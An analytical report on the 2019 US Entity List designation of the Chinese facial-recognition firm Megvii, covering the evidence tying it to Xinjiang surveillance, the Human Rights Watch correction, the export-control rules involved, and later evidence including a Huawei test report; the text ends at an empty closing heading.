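# The US Entity List designation of Megvii in October 2019

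## Megvii in 2019 and the public evidence linking it to Xinjiang

Megvii Technology is a Beijing company that makes facial-recognition software. In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce put it on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that cannot be sent goods, software or technology covered by US export rules without a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, publishes the list. Fortune (2019) reported that 28 Chinese organisations were added in that round, including Megvii and its rivals SenseTime and Yitu. The department linked them to abuses against Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people) and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in north-west China.

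Public evidence connecting Megvii with Xinjiang goes back to August 2017. In May 2019, the New York advocacy group Human Rights Watch published the best-known item, a claim about Megvii in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, its study of a police app. The group withdrew the claim a month later, four months before the listing.

### The company and its customers

Yin Qi started Megvii in 2011 with two classmates from Tsinghua University. Its main product, Face++, is a facial-recognition platform that developers can build into their own products. By 2019 people in China used it to unlock phones, make payments and prove their identity at banks, train stations and airports, according to The Star's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war* (2019). Megvii's customers included the phone makers Lenovo, Xiaomi and Vivo and the ride-hailing company Didi. Megvii claimed more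 than 60 percent of China's cloud-based facial-recognition market by 2018 revenue, according to Ma's *Megvii Technology files for Hong Kong offering* (2019).

The e-commerce group Alibaba held 14.33 percent of the company and its affiliate Ant Financial another 15.1 percent. The three founders owned 16.8 percent between them but kept most of the votes through a second class of shares. These figures come from Caixin Global's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019), which also gives a valuation of over $4 billion after a funding round earlier that year. (Caixin has the round at $590 million; Ma has it at $750 million, with a Bank of China subsidiary and a unit of Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund among the investors.)

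It is harder to determine how much of this business was police work. Megvii filed for a share sale in Hong Kong in late August 2019, which required it to publish its accounts. Revenue for the first half of the year was 949 million yuan, of which 694.8 million, or 73 percent, came from a business line it called "city IoT solutions". Taipei Times (2019) described these as software and sensors that help government agencies and other clients with public safety and traffic. Sales in that line had grown 270 percent in a year, and Megvii was serving 112 Chinese cities. But the category also includes traffic systems and private buildings, so 73 percent is closer to an upper limit on the police share of revenue than to an estimate of it.

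Megvii often sold through system integrators, contractors that combine several suppliers' parts into a complete project for the final customer. An unnamed industry expert told Caixin Global that nobody had found Megvii working directly with public security bodies. But as Human Rights Watch noted, Megvii's website stated in May 2019 that the company "services the Ministry of Public Security" and that 32 provincial and municipal police bureaus used its Urban Eyes security system. The Star credited Megvii's technology with helping the ministry to arrest more than 5,000 fugitives since 2016.

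Both accounts can be true if an integrator signs the contract and the police run the software. A search of police contracts for Megvii's name would then miss some sales, and Megvii could truthfully deny having a contract with a police bureau whose officers use its product every day.

### The campaign in Xinjiang

From late 2016, the Chinese government subjected the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims of Xinjiang to mass detention, forced political indoctrination and tight limits on movement and religion, under what it called the Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism. Human Rights Watch cited estimates of up to one million people in "political education" camps. Bloomberg's *Report shows sophistication of China mass surveillance* gave the US State Department's figure as up to two million and said Chinese authorities disputed it without offering their own. Officials collected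 DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. Police also ran the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a data system that combined records on residents with feeds from cameras and checkpoints and flagged people for investigation. Some of those people were sent to the camps. Beijing said these measures prevented terrorism, and in March 2019 it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014.

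Facial recognition had an obvious place in such a system, at checkpoints and in street cameras, and many Chinese companies could supply it.

### What was public before May 2019

The earliest trace of Megvii in Xinjiang is its exhibit at the China-Eurasia Security Expo in Urumqi, the regional capital, from 17 to 19 August 2017. Sun (2017), in *Face++ shows the technology of facial recognition*, described the product on the stand as a camera, a screen and a host computer that stored a person's facial features the first time they faced the lens. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the event was also Xinjiang's fair for anti-terrorism equipment, and the regional Public Security Department used it to host a forum on AI and video data in policing. The newsletter added that Megvii was "apparently" now an official technical support unit of a public security video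 laboratory.

So Megvii was looking for police customers in Xinjiang during the campaign. Its stand at the fair doesn't show that it made a sale, however, and neither account mentions a Xinjiang buyer.

In April 2019 the New York Times reported that Chinese police well beyond Xinjiang were using facial recognition built to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance. According to AFP's summary in The Jakarta Post (2019), one city in central China had checked whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in a single month. Authorities in Shaanxi province had sought a camera system in 2018 that could sort faces into Uyghur and non-Uyghur. Experts told the Times they knew of no earlier case of a government deliberately using AI for racial profiling.

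This reporting contains little about Megvii. The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* lists it as one of five companies that the Times article connected with developing the technology, along with Yitu, SenseTime, CloudWalk and Hikvision. The 500,000 checks and the Shaanxi request concern police forces, and neither summary ties them to a Megvii product or contract. More was reported about SenseTime, which was pulling back from its work in Xinjiang, according to the Financial Times. Later writers sometimes confused the two companies. New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China* carries an update explaining that SenseTime, not Megvii, had openly admitted that its software was used in Xinjiang.

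In response to the profiling charge, Megvii told the South China Morning Post that it had not designed or customised its products "to target or label ethnic groups", and that they matched individuals against a given database (*Why one of China's largest facial recognition companies faces a US ban*, 2019). If accurate, this rules out a Megvii classifier that labels a face as Uyghur, but police could still load a matching system with a watch list made up mostly of Uyghurs, because the customer supplies the database.

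*Business and Human Rights*, a chapter of the 2019 annual report of the US congressional commission on China, is no more specific. It lists Megvii among nine companies that "reportedly sold technology" to Chinese authorities for surveillance systems. The claim is about China as a whole, and "reportedly" means the commission was repeating what others had published.

### The Human Rights Watch report and its correction

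The Human Rights Watch report of 2 May 2019 was much more concrete than anything before it because it was based on a phone app that police in Xinjiang used to send information to the IJOP and receive orders from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and later that year engaged Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. The copy was version 2.1.2.7762, published on 20 November 2017. The researchers had no username or password and never connected to the police servers. They could rebuild some of the app's screens faithfully but had to rely on the source code for others.

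The code recovered from the app showed in detail how the police sorted people. The app had fields for details such as a resident's blood type and the colour of the family car. It flagged 36 types of person for special attention, including people who seldom used their front door and households that used too much electricity, and it treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. When a checkpoint matched someone on a list, officers could collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or make an immediate arrest. The developer was Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company, then wholly owned by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. A company that knowingly supplied a working part of this app would have helped run the system that sent people to the camps.

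Human Rights Watch identified Face++ as such a supplier. In the original text, the app used Face++ to check whether the photo on an ID card matched the person's face, and to compare the pictures on two documents. According to a footnote, companies had to buy a licence to put Face++ in an app, which implied that Megvii had been paid. In its recommendations, the group urged Face++, CETC, the Hebei developer, Baidu and Hikvision by name to end police business that contributed to abuses. It also asked foreign governments to add CETC "and others named in this report" to their export control lists, which on a plain reading meant putting Megvii on the Entity List.

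On 1 May, the day before the report was published, Megvii told Human Rights Watch that it had no relationship with the IJOP. It told ABC News that it had "no understanding" of why its technology might be in the app, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Megvii accused of providing facial biometrics for repressive Chinese surveillance system*. It told Bloomberg that it had granted no licence for the app, had no access to the platform or the national ID database, and had not seen the full report before it came out.

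In the second message, sent on 27 May through the public relations firm Brunswick, Megvii said that any developer could get Face++ code from a public platform. The code in the police app contained the details of a Face++ account, but Megvii said it had checked its access logs and found that nobody had ever actively used that account.

Those logs would have been weak evidence on their own because only Megvii could see them. Human Rights Watch re-examined the app's code and reached the same conclusion. The Face++ component was in the log-in function, where it would have recognised the user signing in, but it was "inoperable" and was not connected to the screens that police would use. The group accepted that developers often leave dead code in an app.

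In early June, Human Rights Watch published a correction. The corrected text still describes the ID-photo comparison as a feature of the app, but doesn't name a supplier. The original error, then, was to credit Megvii with a working function that checked residents' faces, when the only Face++ code was a disconnected piece of the officers' log-in. Human Rights Watch wrote that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version it had examined. It removed the name from its recommendations but kept the recommendations as relevant to any company that provided public security technology in Xinjiang. Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* reported that Megvii thanked the group for the corrections and pledged to avoid abusive uses of AI.

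The correction settles the matter for one version of the IJOP app. Two independent checks support it, one of them by the organisation that made the accusation, which risked its reputation by retracting it. Anyone who still cites the app as proof of Megvii's involvement in Xinjiang is relying on a claim that the organisation has withdrawn.

Human Rights Watch's findings do not go much further than that. It never had access to the central IJOP system, which it called "largely a black box", and it examined no later version of the app. It made no finding on whether police in Xinjiang had bought Megvii's cameras or software for other purposes. The corrected edition has more on Megvii's police business than the original did, because it adds the footnote about the 32 police bureaus. The footnote does not name the bureaus, so it does not show whether any were in Xinjiang. Megvii also had a separate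 commercial tie to CETC, the parent of the app's developer. Bloomberg had found that the two companies had a contract, and Biometric Update described the licence as covering uses such as paying bills through e-government services and unlocking mobile devices. CETC was deeply involved in the Xinjiang system, but these uses have no evident connection with it.

Some later coverage treated the correction as clearing Megvii of more than it did. The South China Morning Post carefully limited its headline on Dai's article, *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*, to the app. Fortune (2019), writing about the share sale in August, said without qualification that the allegation had turned out to be false, and quoted Megvii's complaint in its prospectus of "significant damages to our reputation".

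### Reports of a possible ban

News that the US government might act against Megvii came out while the original claim still stood. In late May 2019, a week after the Trump administration cut off the telecoms company Huawei, people familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that as many as five more Chinese companies could follow. Bloomberg's *U.S. Considers Blacklisting Up to Five More Chinese Companies Including Hikvision* named two makers of surveillance cameras, Hikvision and Dahua, but not the others. These people said the administration was concerned about the companies' role in helping Beijing repress Uyghurs. Further reports that month named Megvii as one of the five.

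The idea predated the Human Rights Watch report. According to Bloomberg's sources in an article carried by The Japan Times (2019) on 23 May, officials had held off because of trade negotiations with China, which had since stalled. The timing makes it possible that the Face++ error helped to get Megvii onto the list of candidates, but none of the sources said so, and the administration was already weighing action over surveillance in Xinjiang. According to the same article, Megvii and SenseTime, as software specialists, relied less on American parts than the camera makers did.

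The speculation continued after the correction in June. Bloomberg still described Megvii as one of the five when it reported the retraction, and the company replied that it was "not aware of being on any U.S. government list". In its August prospectus, Megvii warned investors that restrictions like those on Huawei would stop it from procuring technology and impair its ability to develop products.

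## What the Commerce Department decided and what the listing prohibits

The Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2019 that it was adding Megvii to the Entity List, effective two days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), names 28 entities. Twenty are police bodies: Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, 18 city and county bureaus under it, and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight are the companies Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek, Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin Science and Technology. On 8 October the State Department added visa restrictions on Chinese officials it believed responsible for human rights abuses, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' client note *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019).

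### The decision and its grounds

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member agency can propose a name. Under the current procedure, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee votes within 30 days unless all the agencies agree to postpone. Adding a party takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. An agency that loses a vote can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and then to the President. The 2019 rule does not record how the agencies voted on Megvii or which agency proposed it.

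The legal test is whether there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is far lower than the one for a criminal conviction. In 1968, the US Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" to describe what a police officer must be able to point to before stopping and frisking someone. The committee must have facts it could state, but it doesn't have to make them public.

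The committee found that the 20 police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the eight companies were "enabling" such activities. The Bureau of Industry and Security said all 28 were listed for the same reason, that they had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

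BIS wrote that the committee had made the required determination for each of the 28, so formally there was a separate judgement about Megvii, but its content is not public. The rule mentions no Megvii product, contract, customer or date. Nor does it define "enabling", which could mean anything from building a system for the Xinjiang police to selling software that a contractor later installed there. It does describe the enabling in the present tense, which goes further than listing Megvii only as a future risk, as the committee could have done.

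The table lists two Beijing addresses for Megvii, apparently two renderings of the same third-floor office. Hikvision and Dahua have addresses in Urumqi as well as Hangzhou. Meiya Pico and Yixin also have addresses in Xinjiang, while iFlytek, SenseTime and Yitu have none there. The addresses are included so that exporters can recognise the listed party, and they are not a reliable guide to which companies worked in the region. A company can supply the Xinjiang police from Beijing through a system integrator, and a branch office in Urumqi might never sell to the police.

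### What needs a licence

The listing requires a licence for anything "subject to the EAR" that goes to Megvii. That phrase covers items in the United States, US-origin items anywhere, and some foreign-made items, whether ordinary or sensitive. An office laptop that another Beijing company could import from the US without a licence therefore needs one if the buyer is Megvii.

The requirement applies whenever Megvii is the purchaser, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user. A distributor therefore can't avoid it by shipping to a reseller that is buying for Megvii. It also applies to shipments from third countries and to transfers within China.

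BIS reviews most license applications under a presumption of denial. It reviews applications case by case for eight export classifications, which broadly cover equipment for detecting explosives and for detecting or guarding against chemical, biological and radiological hazards, along with related software and technology. It also reviews some consumer and medical protective goods case by case; Hogan Lovells gave latex gloves and liquid soap as examples. These items are of little use for building facial recognition, so the presumption of denial applies to nearly everything Megvii would want from American suppliers.

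No licence exceptions apply, so exporters cannot rely on the standing permissions that allow certain shipments without an application. The October 2019 rule exempted only goods that were already on a carrier bound for a port of export on the day it took effect. BIS did not give prior notice or invite comments, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from those requirements.

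### Four transactions

A US distributor, for example, needs a licence to ship Megvii a server with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI models. The requirement applies because the server is in the United States and Megvii is the end user. In 2019 the listing was often the only reason the distributor would have needed a licence, since many GPU servers could go to other Chinese buyers without one.

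The most advanced chips now need a licence for any customer in China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain semiconductors bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Conditions in the Federal Register text require that end-user controls do not prohibit the sale, and that the recipient screens its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The change doesn't help Megvii much, because the Entity List is an end-user control and Megvii's entry still has its own presumption of denial.

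A foreign manufacturer may need a licence to sell Megvii a product with American parts. For sales to China, the EAR generally cover a foreign-made product on account of its US content only if controlled US parts, meaning those that would themselves need a licence to go to China, make up more than 25 percent of its value. A $1,000 Japanese camera with $300 of controlled US parts would therefore need a licence before it could go to Megvii, but one with $200 would not. US parts that can normally be shipped to China without a licence don't count towards the 25 percent, even though a US supplier would need a licence to send the same parts directly to Megvii.

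The EAR's direct product rules also cover certain foreign-made items made with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no US parts. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the versions specific to the Entity List apply only to parties whose entries carry particular footnotes. Megvii's entry had no footnote in 2019. BIS added footnote 4 to it in October 2022 as part of its controls on advanced computing, so a foreign-made chip that was outside the rules in 2019 may need a licence now.

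A US company does not need a licence under the listing to buy Megvii's software, because the Entity List governs what is sent to Megvii. Fortune overstated the rule when it wrote that US firms were "barred from trade" with the listed companies unless they obtained an exemption. The listing did not ban imports or freeze assets. But a purchase can easily lead to an export that does need a licence, such as when the customer sends Megvii unpublished technical specifications, its own source code for integration, or a faulty camera for repair.

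Megvii can download published open-source code without anyone needing a licence. Software is outside the EAR once its owner has published it, which roughly means that anyone can get it and is free to pass it on, though some encryption code has to meet extra conditions. A private repository or engineering help based on unpublished know-how doesn't qualify for this exclusion. Megvii therefore still has access to much of what an AI company uses, including published research and the main American machine-learning frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow.

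### Export controls as a human rights tool

Hogan Lovells singled out the October 2019 action as an example of BIS using the Entity List expressly to target parties for human rights abuses. The regulation may not have been meant for this, since its five examples of conduct that can justify a listing do not include selling facial recognition to a domestic police force. The examples cover support for terrorism, the military capability of states that sponsor it, conventional weapons, obstruction of US checks on how buyers use exports, and conduct that risks breaking the EAR.

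The legal basis for the listing is fairly strong, because the regulation's five examples are only illustrations and "foreign policy interests" is a broad phrase. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) had already widened the grounds for listing with a rule that set licence requirements for parties acting against those interests. The bureau's current regulation also includes "the protection of human rights throughout the world" among US foreign policy interests.

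It is less clear whether export controls suit the purpose. BIS said it aimed to stop items subject to the EAR from being used in the abuses. That makes sense for an American chip inside a police camera in Kashgar. But Megvii's main product is software, so the American contribution might be a chip that trained a model in Beijing long before any police force used it. The listing also restricts hardware for Megvii's phone-unlocking business, and it does not stop Megvii from selling the Xinjiang police products that use Chinese components.

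One argument for the broad version is that computing hardware moves easily between projects, so a licence limited to phone software would be hard to enforce once the servers were in Megvii's data centre. Another is that a government may refuse to supply a company it believes is helping with repression, whether or not the refusal changes the company's behaviour. These arguments support restricting chips more than restricting office equipment.

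### Listing without published evidence

BIS wrote in the rule that the conduct of the 28 entities was concerning enough that reviewing shipments in advance would improve its ability to keep US items from being used in the abuses. On this preventive view, a listing is a decision about whom to supply, so it can rest on weaker evidence than a finding of guilt. There are also practical reasons for secrecy, since the companies could have stockpiled chips if they had been warned. Some of the evidence may have been classified, or might have exposed people in Xinjiang, though BIS did not claim this in the rule.

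These are decent reasons for acting without warning but weaker ones for staying silent afterwards, because silence leaves a listed company to answer a case it hasn't seen.

Megvii has had an explicit right to request removal since it was listed, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that right into the Export Administration Regulations in 2008. Under BIS guidance, the request must be in English and give a basis for removal. BIS estimates that the paperwork takes about 15 hours. It may remove a party that has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. But Megvii would have to make either case without knowing what conduct the committee had in mind when it listed the company.

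A single agency can block removal in the committee, although an agency that favours removal can escalate the case as far as the President. The outcome is final and can't be appealed under the EAR. The committee must also review the list regularly, even without a request, including whether the grounds for each listing still hold.

Outsiders also cannot tell from the rule whether the committee relied on Human Rights Watch's withdrawn claim about the police app, discounted it or had better evidence. The listing reliably shows what the US government concluded about Megvii, but its strength as evidence of what the company did depends on how far one trusts the agencies' unpublished reasons.

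### How far the listing reaches today

Megvii's entry was still active on 23 June 2026, according to AI Analytics' *SpyLedger dossier*, and the sanctions database OpenSanctions also lists it. Both are unofficial compilations of government lists.

The entry is less clear about which Megvii companies it covers. BIS listed "Megvii Technology", which Hogan Lovells matched to the Chinese name of a limited company in Beijing. OpenSanctions has a single record for Megvii that spans China and the Cayman Islands. An Entity List entry does not automatically extend to legally separate parents, subsidiaries or sister companies, but Hogan Lovells warned exporters to check that any such company was not acting as an agent, front or shell for the listed one.

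The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to change this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. Such a company can ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's entry. The restrictions pass from owner to subsidiary, so the rule would cover companies that Megvii majority-owns but not Alibaba or Megvii's other shareholders.

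The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Unless BIS extends it again, Megvii's majority-owned foreign subsidiaries will then come under the same licence requirement as Megvii.

The suspension makes less difference for advanced chips, because other rules depend on where a company has its headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced computing items applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies even when they operate elsewhere. So if Megvii had a genuinely separate subsidiary in Japan, a US exporter could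 currently send it ordinary laptops without a licence under the listing, but would need a licence to send it top-end AI chips.

A Chinese company can also rent time over the internet on chips in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in November 2026 with a rule to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

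The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, an AI chip from 2022. Data centres that share work over a network count together. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

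This rule applies to Megvii because its headquarters are in Beijing, and would apply even if BIS had never listed it. A data centre whose Chinese customers together use less than the threshold needs no licence under the rule, even if Megvii is one of them. The legal status of remote-access arrangements before November is disputed. Morrison Foerster called BIS's statements about it in the rule "significant but contestable". BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

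## Megvii's denial and the evidence that came later

Megvii responded to the listing within a day. Elegant (2019) reported in *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist* that a company representative said by email that there were "no grounds" for it. The representative said projects in Xinjiang had brought in around 1 percent of Megvii's revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019. Megvii attributed the decision to "a misunderstanding of our company and our technology" and said it would raise this with the US government.

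Before Megvii's denial, the public evidence showed the company looking for police customers in Xinjiang but not finding any. In its denial, Megvii confirmed that it had earned money from projects there in 2018, during the mass detentions. It did not name the customers, who could have been police forces or property developers.

Megvii also complained that the US had targeted it "without any evidence", according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Companies Protest Inclusion in U.S. Export Blacklist* (2019). That was a fair description of what BIS had published, but the agencies may have had unpublished evidence in their files.

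Of the four AI companies, only Megvii is reported to have put a number on its Xinjiang business. SenseTime (2019) said in its English statement that it was "deeply disappointed", while in Chinese it strongly opposed the decision and urged the US to re-examine it. Yitu said it would stay in communication with the US government. Lai and Lv (2019) reported in *Hikvision, iFlytek and Other Sanctioned Chinese Firms Protest US Trade Ban* that iFlytek expected little effect on its daily operations and planned to appeal.

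Foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang issued a much broader denial, calling the US accusations "total nonsense" and saying Xinjiang had no human rights problem, according to Ma and Wang (2019), in *Blacklisting of Chinese tech companies slammed*. Megvii's defence didn't depend on that, since a company can deny taking part in abuses without denying that they happened. TechNode's *China closes ranks as AI firms join Huawei on US blacklist* (2019) noted that several of the companies, including Megvii, also said they complied with Chinese law. This is probably true but doesn't help them much, because the surveillance in Xinjiang was government policy.

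### Attempts to get off the list

On 14 October, chief executive Yin Qi wrote to staff that Megvii was "well-equipped for the fight". He called the human rights allegations "ungrounded" and said the company and its lawyers were negotiating with the Commerce Department about alternatives to the ban, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI firm Megvii still planning an IPO after being blacklisted* (2019).

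Yin may have meant that Megvii could cope with the listing, rather than that it would fight it, since in the newspaper's account the line follows a passage about servers and chips that the company could no longer buy directly. Bloomberg later summarised the letter as a vow to "fight" the designation, in an article the South China Morning Post published as *China AI start-up Megvii pushes ahead with IPO despite US blacklisting*. Yin thought the US might lift the ban in the short term, but also told staff that rebuilding the supply chain was "unavoidable".

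One unnamed person told Bloomberg that Megvii was appealing. In November, Bloomberg again reported that the company was trying to get off the Entity List. A lobbying disclosure in U.S. Senate records, with a client entry dated February 2020, lists Megvii's concerns as using "technology solutions in the US market", business development and market access. Those phrases could cover the Entity List designation, but they would be an odd way to describe it.

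No outcome of an appeal is publicly known, and Megvii does not appear to have sued. A single agency could have blocked its removal. BIS removed one party from the Entity List in November 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Megvii was still listed in June 2026.

### The 1 percent figure

Megvii reported 2018 revenue of 1,426.9 million yuan in its Hong Kong prospectus (Zhou, 2019, *MEGVII Files Prospectus at Hong Kong Stock Exchange*). One percent of that is 14.3 million yuan, or about $2 million. If "around 1 percent" is a rounded figure, the true amount could be between 7 million and 21 million yuan.

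This is small compared with what the camera makers earned in the region. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021) puts Dahua's Xinjiang contracts at nearly $1 billion. Healy works for IPVM, a US research and media organisation that covers the surveillance industry, and wrote the report as expert evidence for the Uyghur Tribunal. The report also describes a $46 million Hikvision project in one county that required facial-recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques. If Megvii's figure is right, the company was a minor supplier in Xinjiang, which is the strongest part of its defence.

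But revenue is a poor measure of how much the police used the software. The Hikvision and Dahua contracts paid for cameras, construction and years of operation, and a software licence may be a small part of the cost of such a system. So $2 million of Megvii software could have run inside projects worth far more. Without the licence prices, nobody outside the company can calculate from the 14.3 million yuan how many cameras or faces the software covered.

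The reported statement gave no figure for 2017, when the campaign was already under way and Megvii was exhibiting in Urumqi. According to the statement, Megvii booked no income from Xinjiang in the first six months of 2019, but a police force that installed the software in 2018 could have gone on using it. Still, the lack of income is hard to reconcile with the BIS finding that the eight companies "are enabling" abuses, unless the committee counted software already in place or knew of sales that Megvii's figure left out.

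The figure could also have missed some sales through system integrators. AVCJ's *PE-backed Chinese AI player Megvii files for HK IPO* reports that Megvii typically developed proposals with integrators when it bid for projects, so it would often have known what a project was for. It would have been less likely to know where a contractor later reused or resold its software. Megvii had 339 corporate clients in 112 Chinese cities in mid-2019, according to Caixin Global, while Quartz's *Chinese AI startup Megvii files for Hong Kong listing amid protests* cited a Bloomberg figure of police customers in more than 260 cities. The two counts may use different definitions, but one would expect such a gap if Megvii's clients were often contractors buying for police forces.

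Police outside Xinjiang also wanted to pick out Uyghurs. Healy quotes tenders from Yulin in Guangxi, Suqian in Jiangsu and a project in Gansu that required systems to recognise Uyghur faces, though the report does not link Megvii to any of them. Any income from such work would have been in the other 99 percent of Megvii's revenue, so the company could have earned nothing in Xinjiang and still sold software for tracking Uyghurs. That would be a different charge from BIS's, which was about the campaign in Xinjiang.

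### The ethics measures

Megvii could also point to AI principles it had adopted before the listing. On 8 July 2019, it published six principles for its use of AI: integrity, human oversight, technical robustness and security, fairness and diversity, accountability, and data and privacy protection (Megvii, 2019). It published them two months after the Human Rights Watch accusation, which the group had since corrected, and seven weeks before filing for its share sale.

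The principles committed the company to very little on policing. The firmest promise was "we do not weaponize our technologies", which doesn't obviously apply to a street camera. The privacy principle covers the personal information of "end users", but the end user of a police system is arguably the police officer, not the person being filmed. Megvii also wrote that AI products "should be auditable" but didn't say who would audit them.

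The August prospectus also said that Megvii required customers to promise not to use its technology for "illegal or inappropriate purposes, including infringement of human rights", and that the terms of Face++ included the same condition. According to the South China Morning Post, the company had set up a whistle-blowing procedure and an AI ethics committee that would brief the board on its decisions and recommendations. Yin told investors that these were "real policies, not mere words".

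A contractual promise is only useful if someone checks whether the customer keeps it. When a contractor bought the software, the contractor may have made the promise while the police ran the system. The Chinese government also denied that it was infringing anyone's rights in Xinjiang, so a police bureau there could have signed without changing anything it did.

The committee's external members were the nearest thing to an outside check, and at least one of the people Megvii named never joined. The prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member. Lagarrigue told IPVM that Megvii made an approach in mid-2019 and was turned down later that year, "before that committee was ever assembled". If so, when Megvii filed the prospectus in August, either Lagarrigue had already declined or the committee did not yet exist. In December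 2019, after the Entity List designation, Megvii's president Fu Yingbo still cited the committee at a business summit in Chengdu as part of a "robust system" for putting the principles into practice, according to Megvii (2019).

Megvii also has an AI governance institute, but the company's *Responsible AI* page doesn't mention it or any outside auditor. The page commits Megvii to governance that is "involved, non-confrontational, and action-driven".

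### The Huawei test report

In December 2020, IPVM and the Washington Post published much more specific evidence about Megvii's software. Using a Google search, IPVM had found a confidential report dated 8 January 2018 on Huawei's European website. The report was about a test of Megvii's facial recognition on Huawei's equipment. Huawei deleted the file soon after IPVM asked about it.

It was an interoperability test, which checks whether two companies' products work together. Huawei provided the cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and cloud platform, and Megvii provided the recognition software. According to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), the report lists dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's system that Huawei had verified. One was a "Uyghur alert", which IPVM also translated as "Uyghur alarm", and Huawei marked it as passed. Under "face attribute analysis", Megvii's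 software also passed a check of whether it could determine a person's ethnicity.

The ethnicity check goes beyond the database matching that Megvii had described in its 2019 defence. An alert alone could come from a watch list, but Healy explains that developers have to train a separate system to determine a face's ethnicity. They would probably need thousands of labelled Uyghur faces to do so, which means a matching system wouldn't detect ethnicity by accident.

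The test ran on Nvidia's Tesla P4 chips, a rare public link between American hardware and the kind of use BIS said it wanted to prevent. IPVM did not know whether Nvidia was aware of the test.

Huawei replied that this was "simply a test" and had "not seen real-world application". IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain of that, and published no answer. Huawei later said it was investigating. Megvii repeated its 2019 denial almost word for word and would not discuss the document on the record. But Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities* reports that both companies acknowledged the document to the Post. Huawei's reply also makes little sense if the test never took place. China's foreign ministry dismissed IPVM's article as "purely slander".

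The report is good evidence that Megvii's software had these functions in January 2018, or at least that Huawei recorded them as working. It is not evidence of deployment, because it names no police force, city or installation. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii facial-recognition product and noted that the two companies had completed an interoperability test. Some version of the combination was therefore on sale, but the listing doesn't establish that it included the Uyghur alert. IPVM concluded that the collaboration "further proves" that many Chinese surveillance companies are "deeply implicated in Uyghur repression", which goes beyond what the document supports about Megvii.

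A more innocent explanation is that Megvii included the function to satisfy a specification and no customer ever switched it on. A draft police standard that IPVM uncovered in 2017 included "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" among the functions of a surveillance system, and a published standard from the same year specified ethnicity without naming a group. A supplier that wanted police contracts therefore had a reason to build the feature, or to claim that it had. This explanation would weaken the case that Megvii's software found Uyghurs for the police, but it would not justify the company's claim that it had never designed its products to label ethnic groups.

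### The patent application and later US action

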